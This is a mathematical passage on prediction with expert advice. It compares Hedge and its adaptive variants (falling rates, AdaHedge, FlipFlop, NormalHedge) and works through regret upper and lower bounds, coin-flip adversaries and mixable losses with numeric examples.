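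With ηₜ = 2√(ln N / t), each of the two terms is at most √(T ln N)/2, so the guarantee is √(T ln N), or 48 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. This is √2 times the bound for a known horizon. The average of 1/√t over the T rounds is about twice its final value, so for a given final rate, the term that grows with the rate doubles compared with a constant rate. Rebalancing the two terms reduces the factor of 2 to √2 in the total bound. Gravin and colleagues prove lower bounds for Hedge with varying rates. For two experts, a different algorithm achieves the exact best guarantee at an unknown horizon.

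In the game with one perfect expert, the learner loses about 1.8 in total with the falling rate, 17 with the fixed rate and 45 with doubling. The falling rate starts at about 3, which is high enough for the learner to find the good expert within a few rounds.

### Random losses with a clear best expert

The same advantage appears when the losses are random. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, assume that the lists of losses in different rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and that one expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a gap Δ. For three or more experts, they prove that Hedge with ηₜ = 2√(ln N / t) has an expected regret against that expert of at most

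(4 ln N + 25)/Δ,

however long the game lasts. The learner needs to know neither Δ nor that the losses are random.

The proof splits the game into two phases. For roughly the first 8 ln N/Δ² rounds, noise may make it unclear which expert is best, and the worst-case guarantee limits regret to a multiple of (ln N)/Δ. After that, the best expert very probably leads each of the others by at least Δt/2. Multiplying this lead by ηₜ shows that a trailing expert's weight is at most e^(−Δ√(t ln N)) times the leader's. These weights shrink fast enough that the total regret from the second phase stays bounded however long the game runs.

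For ten experts and Δ = 0.1, the first phase lasts about 1,840 rounds and the regret bound is 342. This bound is lower than the worst-case guarantee √(T ln N) only after about 51,000 rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below (ln N)/(256Δ) once the game is long enough, which is only 0.09 in this example. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow in the same way with N and 1/Δ, but they are too far apart to determine the size of the regret.

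The argument does not require random losses. If, from some round on, one expert leads every other by at least Δt at each round t, regret under the falling rate stays bounded even when an adversary chose the losses. A fixed rate tuned to T lacks this property. In the game with one perfect expert, its regret grows like √(T ln N), as does that of the doubling trick. Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore recommend the falling rate even to a learner that knows T. Their recommendation does not mention that this learner's worst-case regret bound would be √2 times larger.

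The falling rate has its own weakness, because it ignores the size of the losses. Suppose that in the game with one perfect expert, the other nine lose 0.05 per round instead of 1. The good expert is just as easy to spot, but the falling-rate learner now loses about 15 over 1,000 rounds, because small differences move its weights slowly. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that in every game with independent random losses and a unique best expert, falling-rate Hedge eventually has a regret of at least a constant (which depends on N) times 1/Δ, even where the differences between experts are so regular that a learner with a higher rate could find the best one at once.

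### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, from van Erven, Koolen and colleagues, in *Adaptive Hedge*, and in a refined form from de Rooij and colleagues, sets the rate from what has happened in the game. The standard tuning assumes that the mixture loss exceeds the mix loss by the full η/8 in every round. But the learner can compute the actual difference, called the mixability gap, after every round. Let G be the running total of these gaps. AdaHedge uses

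ηₜ = (ln N)/G,

with G taken over the earlier rounds, which keeps it in balance with the other part of the regret, (ln N)/η.

At the start G is 0 and η is infinite, so the first bet is split evenly. Suppose there are two experts, and in the first round A loses 1 and B loses 0. The mixture loss is ½, and the mix loss is 0 because with an infinite rate it equals the increase in the leader's cumulative loss. G becomes ½, the rate becomes (ln 2)/0.5 ≈ 1.39, and B gets 80% of the next bet. If B then loses 1 and A loses 0, the mixture loss is 0.8 and the mix loss is 0.66, so G rises to 0.64 and the rate falls to 1.08.

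Since G never decreases, the rate never rises, and the step about falling rates applies. The mix losses exceed L* by at most (ln N)/η_T, which is at most G, so regret is at most 2G. It remains to limit G. At a small rate the gap is about η/2 times v, the variance of the losses under the bet, so with η = (ln N)/G each round adds about v ln N to G². G therefore grows roughly like √(V ln N), where V is the sum of the variances. The exact result of de Rooij and colleagues for losses between 0 and 1 is

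regret ≤ 2√(V ln N) + (4/3) ln N + 2.

On hard data v can be as large as ¼ in every round, and the bound becomes √(T ln N) plus the small terms, which is 53 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. A second version of the bound depends only on the losses, and its main term is 2√(L*(T − L*) ln N / T). This term is small if the best expert loses very little or almost all the time. If the best of the ten experts loses 50, the guarantee is 35. A learner that knew in advance that the best expert would lose at most 50 would have a guarantee of 17.5.

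AdaHedge also doesn't need to know the range of the losses. Multiplying them all by a constant, or adding the same amount to every expert's loss in a round, leaves its bets unchanged. In the game where nine experts lose 0.05 per round, it bets exactly as it would if they lost 1, and its total loss is about 0.07 instead of 15. Rounds in which all experts lose the same amount have no effect. De Rooij and colleagues illustrate why this matters with advisers who monitor a portfolio and usually recommend no change, since asking them more often should not make the learner's problem harder.

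On easy data the weight concentrates on one expert, the variance disappears and G stops growing. Van Erven and colleagues prove that AdaHedge has constant regret in a probabilistic setting where one expert has a strictly smaller average loss than all the others.

### FlipFlop

AdaHedge can still treat easy data as hard. A few difficult rounds early on raise G, which lowers the learning rate and spreads the weights more evenly. The losses then have a higher variance under those weights, which raises G again. Follow the leader avoids this because its learning rate is always infinite. For losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes, but an adversary can make the lead change constantly.

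One way to combine follow the leader and AdaHedge is to treat them as two experts and run Hedge on top of them. However, the regret bound for this upper layer is of order √T, which may be far more than the regret of either method.

FlipFlop, also from de Rooij and colleagues, instead switches between following the leader and using AdaHedge's rate. It keeps a separate total of mixability gaps for each. It starts by following the leader, moves to AdaHedge when the follow-the-leader total exceeds 1.91 times the AdaHedge total, and moves back when the AdaHedge total exceeds 1.24 times the follow-the-leader total. The weights always depend on all past losses, so a switch changes only the rate. De Rooij and colleagues prove that FlipFlop's regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader plus 4.64, and also at most 5.64√(L*(T − L*) ln N / T) plus terms that don't grow with T. Combining the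 two guarantees makes the constants large. For ten experts, 1,000 rounds and a best expert that loses 500, the second bound is about 236, including the terms that don't grow with T.

### Four simulated games

De Rooij and colleagues tested these methods on four games with two experts and 1,000 rounds. They set the first round by hand. In each later round, one expert lost 1 and the other lost 0, with the losing expert chosen to keep expert B's lead close to a chosen curve. They also tested Hedge with η = 1, Hedge with η = 0.0745 (the best fixed rate for 1,000 rounds), NormalHedge, which has no learning rate, and an algorithm by Hazan and Kale that uses a low rate tuned to the variation in the losses.

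| B's lead after t rounds | Final losses of A and B | Low regret | High or growing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 499.5 and 500 | Hazan–Kale, Hedge with η = 0.0745, AdaHedge | Follow the leader (about 500), Hedge with η = 1 (about 120) |
| About 1.5 | 501 and 499 | Follow the leader (0.5), FlipFlop, NormalHedge | Both fixed rates, AdaHedge, Hazan–Kale |
| About t^0.4 | 508 and 492 | Follow the leader, Hedge with η = 1, FlipFlop, NormalHedge | Hedge with η = 0.0745, AdaHedge, Hazan–Kale |
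| About t^0.6 | 532 and 468 | The same four and AdaHedge | Hedge with η = 0.0745, Hazan–Kale |

The first two games differ only in a small head start for B, but follow the leader is the worst method in the first and the best in the second. FlipFlop incurs extra regret in the first game while it follows the leader, though these periods are short. In the third game, B is clearly better by the end, but AdaHedge's learning rate has fallen too far for its weights to concentrate on B. In the fourth, B's lead grows like t^0.6, and the weights do concentrate. NormalHedge did well in every game except the first, where its regret was acceptable but relatively large. De Rooij and colleagues had no explanation for this.

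These tiny artificial games were built to separate the methods, but evidence from practice also favours high rates. De Rooij and colleagues cite the work on forecasting electricity consumption, where rates higher than the theory recommends often did better. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) combined the forecasts of many randomly generated neural networks for quarterly growth in US GDP. Follow the leader and AdaHedge did best, and the combined forecasts cut the mean squared error by up to 54% compared with forecasting the historical mean. Because economic data depend on their own past, Ballarin and colleagues also extended the bounded-regret result for falling-rate Hedge to losses whose dependence fades quickly enough over time.

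Nobody has found a version of Hedge whose regret is always within a constant factor of that of the best fixed learning rate in hindsight. De Rooij and colleagues posed this general problem and solved a small case of it. They showed that with two experts and losses of 0 or 1, if any fixed rate keeps regret bounded, so does follow the leader, and therefore FlipFlop.

### Between random and adversarial

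Hedge with a falling learning rate has the best possible regret growth rates both when the losses are fully adversarial and when they are random with a clear best expert. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, studied the cases in between. In each round of their game, an adversary picks a probability distribution from a fixed set unknown to the learner and draws the losses from that distribution. The losses are independent and random if the set contains only one distribution, and the game is the ordinary adversarial one if it contains all distributions.

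N₀ is the number of experts that are best in expectation under at least one distribution in the set. Δ₀ is the smallest gap in expected loss per round between any other expert and the best one, under any of these distributions. For example, suppose the adversary can choose expected losses of (0, 1, 0.6) or (1, 0, 0.6) for three experts, or any mixture of the two. Either of the first two experts can be best, so N₀ = 2. The third is never best, and its smallest gap is 0.1, under an even mixture, so Δ₀ = 0.1.

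Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret grows like

√(T ln N₀) + (ln N)/Δ₀.

In a long game, only the N₀ experts that could be best should matter. But with the usual falling rate, proportional to √(ln N / t), Hedge's regret can grow like √(T ln N) as soon as N₀ is 2. With a million experts, that is about 4.5 times √(T ln 2), constants aside. Dropping ln N from the rate helps, but regret then grows like (ln N₀)√T, which is still more than necessary. The same argument applies to AdaHedge, because its rate on these losses behaves much like a pre-set one.

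The lower bound for the usual rate applies only with more than 10²³ experts, whatever constant the learner uses in its rate. Bilodeau and colleagues report simulations that agree with their theory, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the usual rate would do badly with a hundred experts.

The ln N in the learning rate is the entropy of the even split, where entropy measures how spread out a bet is. Their algorithm FTRL-CARE uses the entropy of the current bet instead, which falls to about ln N₀ or less once the bet has moved to the experts that matter. They also give Meta-CARE, which runs Hedge over FTRL-CARE and falling-rate Hedge and achieves the best growth rate of regret for every N₀ and Δ₀ without knowing either.

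### NormalHedge

NormalHedge, which Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu introduced in 2009, has no learning rate to set. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, analyse a variant that works as follows. Let xᵢ be the learner's regret so far against expert i, or 0 if that regret is negative. The learner bets in proportion to

xᵢ exp(xᵢ²/(2τ)),

so an expert that has lost more than the learner gets nothing. The number τ is an internal clock. After each round the learner moves it forward by just enough to keep the total of τ^(−1/2) exp(xᵢ²/(2τ)) over all experts constant.

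Hedge gives expert i a weight that grows exponentially, at rate η, with the learner's regret against it. Multiplying each such exponential by exp(−η²τ/2), a correction for elapsed time, and integrating over all η gives τ^(−1/2) exp(xᵢ²/(2τ)), up to a constant. The algorithm thus behaves like a blend of Hedge at every learning rate.

The constant total leads directly to a guarantee. Let τ₀ be the clock's starting value, and suppose a share ε of the experts each have xᵢ ≥ x. Their part of the total can't exceed the whole, so ετ^(−1/2) exp(x²/(2τ)) ≤ τ₀^(−1/2). Solving for x gives

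x ≤ √(τ(ln(τ/τ₀) + 2 ln(1/ε))).

This bounds the ε-quantile regret, the regret against the εN-th best expert, for every ε at once. Setting ε = 1/N gives the ordinary regret.

The losses determine how far the clock τ moves. In each round, square the difference between the learner's loss and each expert's loss, and average the squares with weights qᵢ proportional to (1 + xᵢ²/τ) exp(xᵢ²/(2τ)). The sum of these averages over the game, V_T, measures variation, so rounds in which all experts lose the same add nothing to it. Freund and colleagues prove that τ never exceeds τ₀ + 2V_T if the clock starts late enough. For losses between 0 and 1, that start is τ₀ = 512e² ln N, or about 8,700 for ten experts. The bound on ordinary regret is then at least 200 even if V_T is 0, about four times what falling-rate Hedge guarantees for 1,000 rounds. The bound becomes useful only in much longer games.

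In 2016 Freund asked for a bound of order √(V_T ln(1/ε)) with the squares in V_T weighted by the learner's own bet, but Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that no algorithm can achieve it. The weights qᵢ instead come from the curvature of the function in the algorithm. They remain positive for experts on which the learner bets nothing, so V_T can keep growing after the learner has settled on a perfect expert. Freund and colleagues therefore also prove the bound with a smaller quantity that leaves out experts with negative regret until they return to contention.

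Freund and colleagues have since removed the logarithm of V_T from their upper bound and strengthened their lower bound, so both now have the form √((V_T + ln N) ln(1/ε)) up to constant factors. They leave the details to a later paper. The lower bound they prove in full uses an adversary that tosses a coin for every loss to make it +σ or −σ. Against any algorithm, for some number of experts of order 1/ε², some outcome of the tosses makes the ε-quantile regret at least (√(2 ln(1/ε)) − 6) times the square root of the summed σ². This bound is positive only when ε is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

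## Random losses: a limit on every algorithm

A learner that knows T can use Hedge to keep its regret below √(T ln N / 2). When there are many experts and many rounds, no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller bound. The adversary that proves this doesn't need to know anything about the learner. In each round it flips a fair coin for every expert and assigns a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

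The learner sets its weights before the coins are flipped, so its expected mixture loss is ½ in every round, whatever weights it chooses. Over T rounds, every learner has an expected loss of T/2, including Hedge, follow the leader and a fixed even split. Each expert's expected loss is also T/2, so the learner has zero expected regret against any expert chosen before the game. But regret compares the learner with whichever expert turned out best. Seldin explains that this expert is the luckiest of N tries, while the learner gets only one.

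The expected regret is therefore T/2 minus the expected value of the smallest total loss among the experts. Regret can't be below its average on every sequence of coin flips, so for every algorithm some fixed sequence of losses gives at least this much regret.

### The luckiest of N experts

An expert's cumulative loss is the number of heads in T fair coin flips, which has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2. When T is large, expert i's loss is about T/2 − (√T/2)Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The expected regret is then about √T/2 times the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables.

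This maximum is at most √(2 ln N) on average. For any s > 0, e^(s·max Zᵢ) is at most Σᵢ e^(sZᵢ), which has expected value Ne^(s²/2). Since e^(s·E[max Zᵢ]) is no larger than the expected value of e^(s·max Zᵢ), taking logarithms gives

E[max Zᵢ] ≤ (ln N)/s + s/2,

and s = √(2 ln N) makes the right side √(2 ln N).

For large N the maximum also comes close to this limit. The probability that a normal variable exceeds a large x is about e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). If x = c√(2 ln N) with c below 1, the expected number of experts above x is about N^(1−c²)/(x√(2π)), which increases without bound as N grows. At least one expert then almost certainly exceeds x, even if c is close to 1. The expected regret therefore approaches (√T/2) · √(2 ln N) = √(T ln N / 2), the same expression as Hedge's guarantee.

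### Many experts and few experts

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, for any ε > 0, if N is large enough, and T is large enough for that N, every algorithm has a regret of at least (1 − ε)√(T ln N / 2) on some list of losses. The constant ½ under the square root in Hedge's guarantee is therefore the best possible in the limit of large N and T.

For the formula √((T/2) ln N) to hold, the number of rounds T has to grow before the number of experts N. Suppose there are a million experts and ten rounds, and fair coin flips set the losses. Each expert has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never losing, so nearly a thousand of them should finish with no loss. The learner's expected regret is then about 5, while the formula gives 8.3.

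Even with T large, the coins approach Hedge's bound slowly as N grows. These are the figures for 1,000 rounds.

| Experts | Expected maximum of N normals | Regret from coins | Hedge's bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 9 | 19 | 48% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 24 | 34 | 72% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 40 | 48 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 51 | 59 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 77 | 83 | 93% |

The ratio reaches 99% only at around 10⁷⁰ experts, and the game would have to be long enough for the normal approximation to hold.

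For ten experts over 1,000 rounds, the coin-flip losses show that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 24, while Hedge guarantees at most 34. A better algorithm or a stronger adversary might narrow this gap. With two experts, a stronger adversary flips a single coin in each round, and A loses 1 on heads while B loses 1 on tails. The expected regret is then about √(T/(2π)), or 12.6 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 8.9 for separate coins. Separate coins produce less regret because they give both experts the same loss in about half the rounds, which leaves the difference between their total losses unchanged.

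### Bounds for finite games

For any particular N and T, the coin-flip bound is a finite sum. The luckiest expert's expected loss is

Σₖ P(H ≥ k)^N, for k from 1 to T,

where H is the number of heads in T flips, because the smallest of N losses is at least k only if all of them are. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the normal approximation is close enough to this sum that the figure of 24 stands.

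A general formula is harder to obtain. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, proved one for every T ≥ 7 and every N from 2 to e^(T/3). Leaving out a correction factor that is close to 1 when T is much larger than ln N, their result is

regret ≥ (√T/2) · [(1 − e^(−√(ln N)/7.8)) · (√(2 ln N − 2 ln ln N) − 1) − 1].

The bound has the right leading constant as N and T grow, but it is weak at ordinary values of both. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the right side is about −14, which is no constraint. The right side becomes positive only at about 27,000 experts. For a million experts and 1,000 rounds it is less than 7, although the learner's expected regret on the coin-flip losses is about 77.

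The weakness comes from the proof. Orabona and Pal set a threshold close to the expected maximum and prove a lower bound on the probability that some expert passes it. For ten experts this bound is 18%, while the true probability is close to 40%. When no expert passes, they replace the best expert's lead with a pessimistic, negative estimate for a single expert. *Dying Experts* (2019) also reduces the problem to the maximum of sums of random signs, but then applies a general inequality by Michel Talagrand.

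### When losses are rare

Freund and Schapire apply the result of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues to their guarantee, L ≤ L* + √(2L̃ ln N) + ln N, where L̃ is an upper bound on the best expert's loss. They conclude that no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor.

A biased-coin example shows that the constant is also right. Suppose each expert loses 1 with a small probability q in each round, and let L̃ = qT. The learner's expected loss is qT, and each expert's loss has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)T). The best of many experts therefore has a loss about √(2q(1 − q)T ln N) below qT. This gap approaches √(2L̃ ln N) as q shrinks and T grows.

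With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and q = 0.05, the best expert almost always loses less than 50. The random losses give the learner an expected regret of about 10.6, compared with the guarantee of 17.5 when the best expert's loss is at most 50.

### Options that overlap

The coin-flip proof requires the adversary to set each expert's loss independently, which is impossible in some problems. Suppose the learner must choose 10 out of 1,000 components in each round, and its loss is the sum of the chosen components' losses. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible choices, and Hedge can treat each one as an expert. But two choices that share nine components must have similar losses, so the luckiest choice typically beats the average by less than it would if the losses were independent.

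Fan, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings*, prove that with d components and M permitted choices, every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(T log M / log d). Their proof finds about log M / log d components on which the permitted choices include every possible combination, so the adversary can put its random losses on those components alone.

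Hedge's guarantee is of order √(T log M), which is within a factor of √(log d) of the best possible. Fan and colleagues prove that when the learner must choose exactly m components, with m between log d and √d, Hedge's regret does grow like √(T log M), and another algorithm's regret is lower by the full factor of √(log d). For ordinary experts, whose losses can be independent, Hedge has the best growth rate.

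### The prediction game behind the proof

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied a game in which every outcome is 0 or 1. In each round, the experts announce forecasts between 0 and 1, the learner announces its own, and then the learner sees the outcome. Everyone's loss is the distance between their forecast and the outcome. An algorithm for the betting game can play this game by forecasting the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, so a lower bound here also applies to the betting game.

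The adversary produces the coin-flip losses by giving each expert a random list of 0s and 1s as its forecasts and flipping another coin for each outcome. The learner may see all the lists before the game starts, since they do not help it guess the outcomes.

When the learner knows the lists, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found its best strategy. Before each round the learner treats all later outcomes as coin flips. It works out the best expert's expected final loss if the next outcome is 0, called v₀, and if it is 1, called v₁. It then forecasts

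½ + (v₀ − v₁)/2.

If the outcome is 0, the learner loses this amount, and the best expert's expected final loss rises by (v₀ − v₁)/2, from the average of v₀ and v₁ to v₀. The difference is ½, and it is also ½ if the outcome is 1. After T rounds the learner's regret is therefore T/2 minus the best expert's expected loss at the start, whatever the outcomes were. Random coin flips give the same expected regret, so an adversary that has to commit to the experts' lists can do no better than flip coins for the outcomes.

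An adversary that can adjust the experts' forecasts during the game can force slightly more regret than one that must fix them in advance. With three experts and four rounds, it forces a regret of 17/16 instead of 1.

### Hedge's two constants

Freund and Schapire also proved a limit of another kind, which does not involve T. For any β, Hedge guarantees L ≤ cL* + a ln N with c = ln(1/β)/(1 − β) and a = 1/(1 − β). Their Theorem 3 concerns any algorithm with a guarantee of this form whose constants hold for every number of experts and every list of losses. For each β between 0 and 1, such an algorithm must have

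c ≥ ln(1/β)/(1 − β) or a ≥ 1/(1 − β).

With β = ½, for example, no algorithm can have both c below 1.39 and a below 2. An algorithm with c = 1.01 needs an a of about 50. With c = 1, the first condition fails for every β, so no finite a is large enough. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret of at most a ln N for all T, which the coin flips also show.

Theorem 3 requires the same constants to work for every N, so it leaves open whether some algorithm does better with ten experts. It also does not cover guarantees with a separate term in T, such as (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

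The proof uses a theorem by Vovk about games in which the experts make decisions, the adversary picks an outcome, and the loss depends on both. It compares the learner's loss with the mix loss, which in terms of β is

m = −ln(Σᵢ pᵢβ^(ℓᵢ)) / ln(1/β).

Let c(β) be the smallest ratio of loss to mix loss that the learner can guarantee in any round, whatever the experts' decisions and weights. Since the mix losses sum to at most L* + (ln N)/ln(1/β), a learner that achieves this ratio has a guarantee with constants c(β) and c(β)/ln(1/β). Vovk proved the harder converse, that for every β, any guarantee with constants c and a must satisfy c ≥ c(β) or a ≥ c(β)/ln(1/β).

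Freund and Schapire then needed a game in which c(β) is as large as Hedge's c. In their game, the learner divides a stake among K items, the adversary names one item, and the learner loses the share it put on that item. There are K equally weighted experts, and each puts its whole stake on a different item.

1. Whatever the learner does, some item holds at least 1/K of its stake, so the adversary can make it lose at least 1/K.
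2. Whichever item the adversary names, one expert loses 1 and the others lose 0. The total weight falls by the fraction (1 − β)/K, so the mix loss is −ln(1 − (1 − β)/K)/ln(1/β).
3. The ratio c(β) is therefore at least ln(1/β) / (−K ln(1 − (1 − β)/K)).
4. As K grows, the denominator approaches 1 − β, and the ratio approaches Hedge's c. Dividing by ln(1/β) gives Hedge's a.

An algorithm for the betting game can play this game by mixing the experts' decisions, so the limit applies to it too. The construction works because it leaves almost no slack in the inequalities of the 1997 proof. The straight-line inequality is exact for losses of 0 and 1, and 1 + x ≤ e^x is nearly exact when the total weight falls by a tiny fraction.

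### Better constants for yes-or-no outcomes

With only two items, the denominator in step 3 is 2 ln(2/(1 + β)), which is larger than 1 − β. The limit is therefore weaker, and in the game of yes-or-no outcomes a learner can reach it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, building on Vovk's earlier algorithm, prove that

L ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / (2 ln(2/(1 + β))).

For β = ½ the constants are 1.20 and 1.74, compared with Hedge's 1.39 and 2.

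Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' learner keeps weights much as Hedge does, but moves its forecast from the weighted average towards the nearer of 0 and 1. In one version with β = ½, it forecasts 0.79 when the average is 0.75, and 1 when the average is above about 0.93. If the best of ten experts loses at most 50, this learner's regret is at most √(50 ln 10) + (log₂ 10)/2 ≈ 12.4, compared with 17.5 for Hedge in the general game. The improvement depends on the learner seeing the experts' forecasts before making its own. They note that Kivinen and Warmuth obtained the same bound for outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1.

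### Losses with constant regret

A loss function is called η-mixable if c(β) equals 1 for a suitable β. For such losses, Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, described in *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017), has regret at most (ln N)/η however long the game lasts. It updates the weights as Hedge does, but then issues a single forecast whose loss is at most the mix loss for every possible outcome.

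Two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. With η = 2, the mix loss is −½ ln(½ + ½e^(−2)) ≈ 0.283 whether the outcome is 0 or 1. A forecast of ½ has a loss of 0.25, which is below the mix loss. Following an expert drawn at random would have an expected loss of ½.

Under absolute loss, no forecast has a loss at or below the mix loss for both outcomes, because the mix loss is below ½ for every η > 0 and every forecast has a loss of at least ½ for one outcome.

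In *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth found the best constants for several losses with yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the loss of a forecast z when the outcome is 1.

| Loss | Formula | Regret at most | With ten experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln z | ln N | 2.3 |
| Hellinger | 1 − √z | (ln N)/√2 | 1.6 |
| Square | (1 − z)² | (ln N)/2 | 1.2 |
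| Absolute | 1 − z | Grows like √(T ln N) | 34 for 1,000 rounds |

Haussler and colleagues also proved, with random outcomes, that no algorithm can improve on the first three constants when N and T are large. The square loss shows why coins do so little damage here. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, and each expert forecasts ½ + h or ½ − h at random in each round. The best forecast is ½, with a loss of ¼. An expert's loss is ¼ + h² plus or minus h, so straying from ½ costs it h² per round on average, but gives it a chance to be lucky. Over T rounds the luckiest of many experts beats the learner by about

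h√T · √(2 ln N) − h²T.

The best choice of h makes this bound (ln N)/2, which does not depend on T. With the absolute loss, all forecasts have the same expected loss when the outcome is a fair coin flip, so experts can forecast 0 or 1 at random without increasing their expected loss. The luckiest expert's lead then grows like √T.

The logarithmic loss is the simplest case. With η = 1, the weighted average of the experts' probabilities has a loss equal to the mix loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also describe Shtarkov's method, which is optimal when T is known and the experts' forecasts depend only on past outcomes. It gives each possible sequence of outcomes a probability proportional to the highest probability any expert gives it. Its regret is the same on every sequence and never exceeds ln N.

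*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) attributes to Vovk the result that a learner can guarantee constant regret only if the loss is mixable. According to *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023), the square loss for forecasts of a number in a range of width w is mixable for η up to 2/w², so the regret bound grows with w². In *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) extended mixability to square-loss forecasts with more than two outcomes and applied their algorithm to football and tennis matches.

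The mixture loss in the betting game has no such curvature. A learner who splits a stake evenly between two experts loses the average of their losses, and so gains nothing by splitting. Freund and Schapire acknowledge that many of the special cases Hedge covers have better algorithms. Hedge's guarantee is weaker in those cases because it assumes only that the losses are bounded.

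## An adversary that alternates and then favours one expert

With few experts, coin flips do not determine Hedge's worst-case regret. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge with the best fixed learning rate has regret of at most 59, while an adversary that flips one coin per round forces about 40. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) uses these coin flips to prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below √(T/(2π)) − 0.6. Either Hedge's worst-case regret is well below 59, or another adversary can force much more regret than the coin flips do.

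Gravin and colleagues built an adversary aimed at Hedge that forces more regret than the coins do. In long games, it forces a regret of √(T ln N / 2) for every even number of experts. The best earlier lower bound for Hedge that they cite is ¼√(T log₂ N), from a 2013 manuscript by György, Pál and Szepesvári. That bound is smaller by a factor of 2.35, and for two experts and 10,000 rounds it is 25, which is less than the coins force.

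### Two phases against two experts

In every round, the adversary gives one of two experts, A and B, a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. It alternates which expert gets the 1 until the last T^(3/4) rounds, when it always gives the 1 to A.

The alternation exploits the cost of reacting. When the adversary penalises A and then B from a tie, the learner loses ½ + 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and each expert loses 1, so the regret grows by

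1/(1 + e^(−η)) − ½ = ½ − 1/(e^η + 1),

which is about η/4 when η is small. There are nearly T/2 such pairs of rounds, so the alternation costs about ηT/8.

The final run also starts from a tie. When B is d ahead, the learner still has a share of 1/(e^(ηd) + 1) on A, and loses that much in the round. Adding up these losses and replacing the sum with an integral gives

(1/η) ∫₀^∞ dx/(eˣ + 1) = (ln 2)/η.

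These are the two terms of the upper bound, ηT/8 and (ln N)/η, with N = 2. Lowering η reduces the regret from the alternation but increases the regret from the run. The two terms sum to at least √(T ln 2 / 2) for any η, and the adversary does not need to know η.

The run lasts T^(3/4) rounds, which is 1,000 in a game of 10,000. At any sensible rate, 1/η is of order √T, and the run has to last much longer than that for the learner to incur the full (ln 2)/η. It also has to be much shorter than T to leave enough rounds for the alternation.

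| η | Cost of 9,000 alternating rounds | Cost of the final 1,000 rounds | Regret | Upper bound for this η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.0235 (best in theory) | 26.5 | 29.7 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 14.1 | 70.4 | 76.4 |
| 0.1 | 112.4 | 7.2 | 119.6 | 131.9 |

Most of the remaining gap arises because the run is longer than necessary. At η = 0.0235 the learner has less than 1% of its weight on A after 200 rounds, so the other 800 add almost nothing to its regret. An adversary that knows η can shorten the run to about 250 rounds and use the rest for alternation, which raises the regret to 58.3.

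### Why the worst adversary has this shape

With two experts, the probabilities Hedge assigns depend only on the gap d between the experts' cumulative losses. Gravin and colleagues note that an adversary does no worse by using only losses of 0 and 1, so in each round it can widen the gap by 1, narrow it by 1 or leave it unchanged.

When the gap is d, a round that widens it adds 1/(e^(ηd) + 1) to the regret, which is the learner's share on the trailing expert. A round that narrows it subtracts the same amount, because the best expert's loss rises by 1 while the learner loses only its share on that expert. If both experts have the same loss in a round, the regret doesn't change.

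With a fixed η, none of these amounts depends on the round. The adversary can therefore rearrange any game into one climb from a tie to the final gap, plus a number of back-and-forth steps between some d and d + 1. A back-and-forth step adds

1/(e^(ηd) + 1) − 1/(e^(η(d+1)) + 1),

and this is largest at d = 0, where the learner moves its stake most in response to one loss. So the adversary should do all its alternating at the tie. A round that leaves the gap unchanged is wasted, since one more step of the climb would have added something. What remains is alternation at a tie followed by a straight climb. The climb has to come last, because going back to the tie would return everything it gained.

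### More than two experts

When the number of experts N is even, the adversary splits them into two teams of N/2. In the first phase the teams take turns losing, and the learner's weight moves between them exactly as it moved between A and B. This phase again adds about ηT/8 to the regret.

In the final run the adversary picks one expert and penalises all the others. In a round where this expert is d ahead, the learner loses (N − 1)/(e^(ηd) + N − 1), and these losses add up to about (ln N)/η. The total regret again matches the upper bound term by term.

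With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the two-team adversary forces a regret of about 31 when its final run lasts 178 rounds, and 33.4 when it lasts 46. Independent coin flips give a regret of 24, and Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 34.

If N is odd, the teams are unequal. One has (N + 1)/2 experts and the other (N − 1)/2, so a pair of rounds costs (1 − 1/N²)η/4 instead of η/4. After the learner has chosen the best η, the adversary forces at least

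√(1 − 1/N²) · √(T ln N / 2).

The correction factor is 0.94 for three experts and 0.98 for five. Gravin and colleagues leave open whether another adversary can close the 6% gap for three experts.

Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound for Hedge with overlapping options that also holds for every fixed learning rate η. When the learner must choose m of d components, their proof treats rates above and below √(m ln(d/m)/T) separately.

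### Learning rates that change during the game

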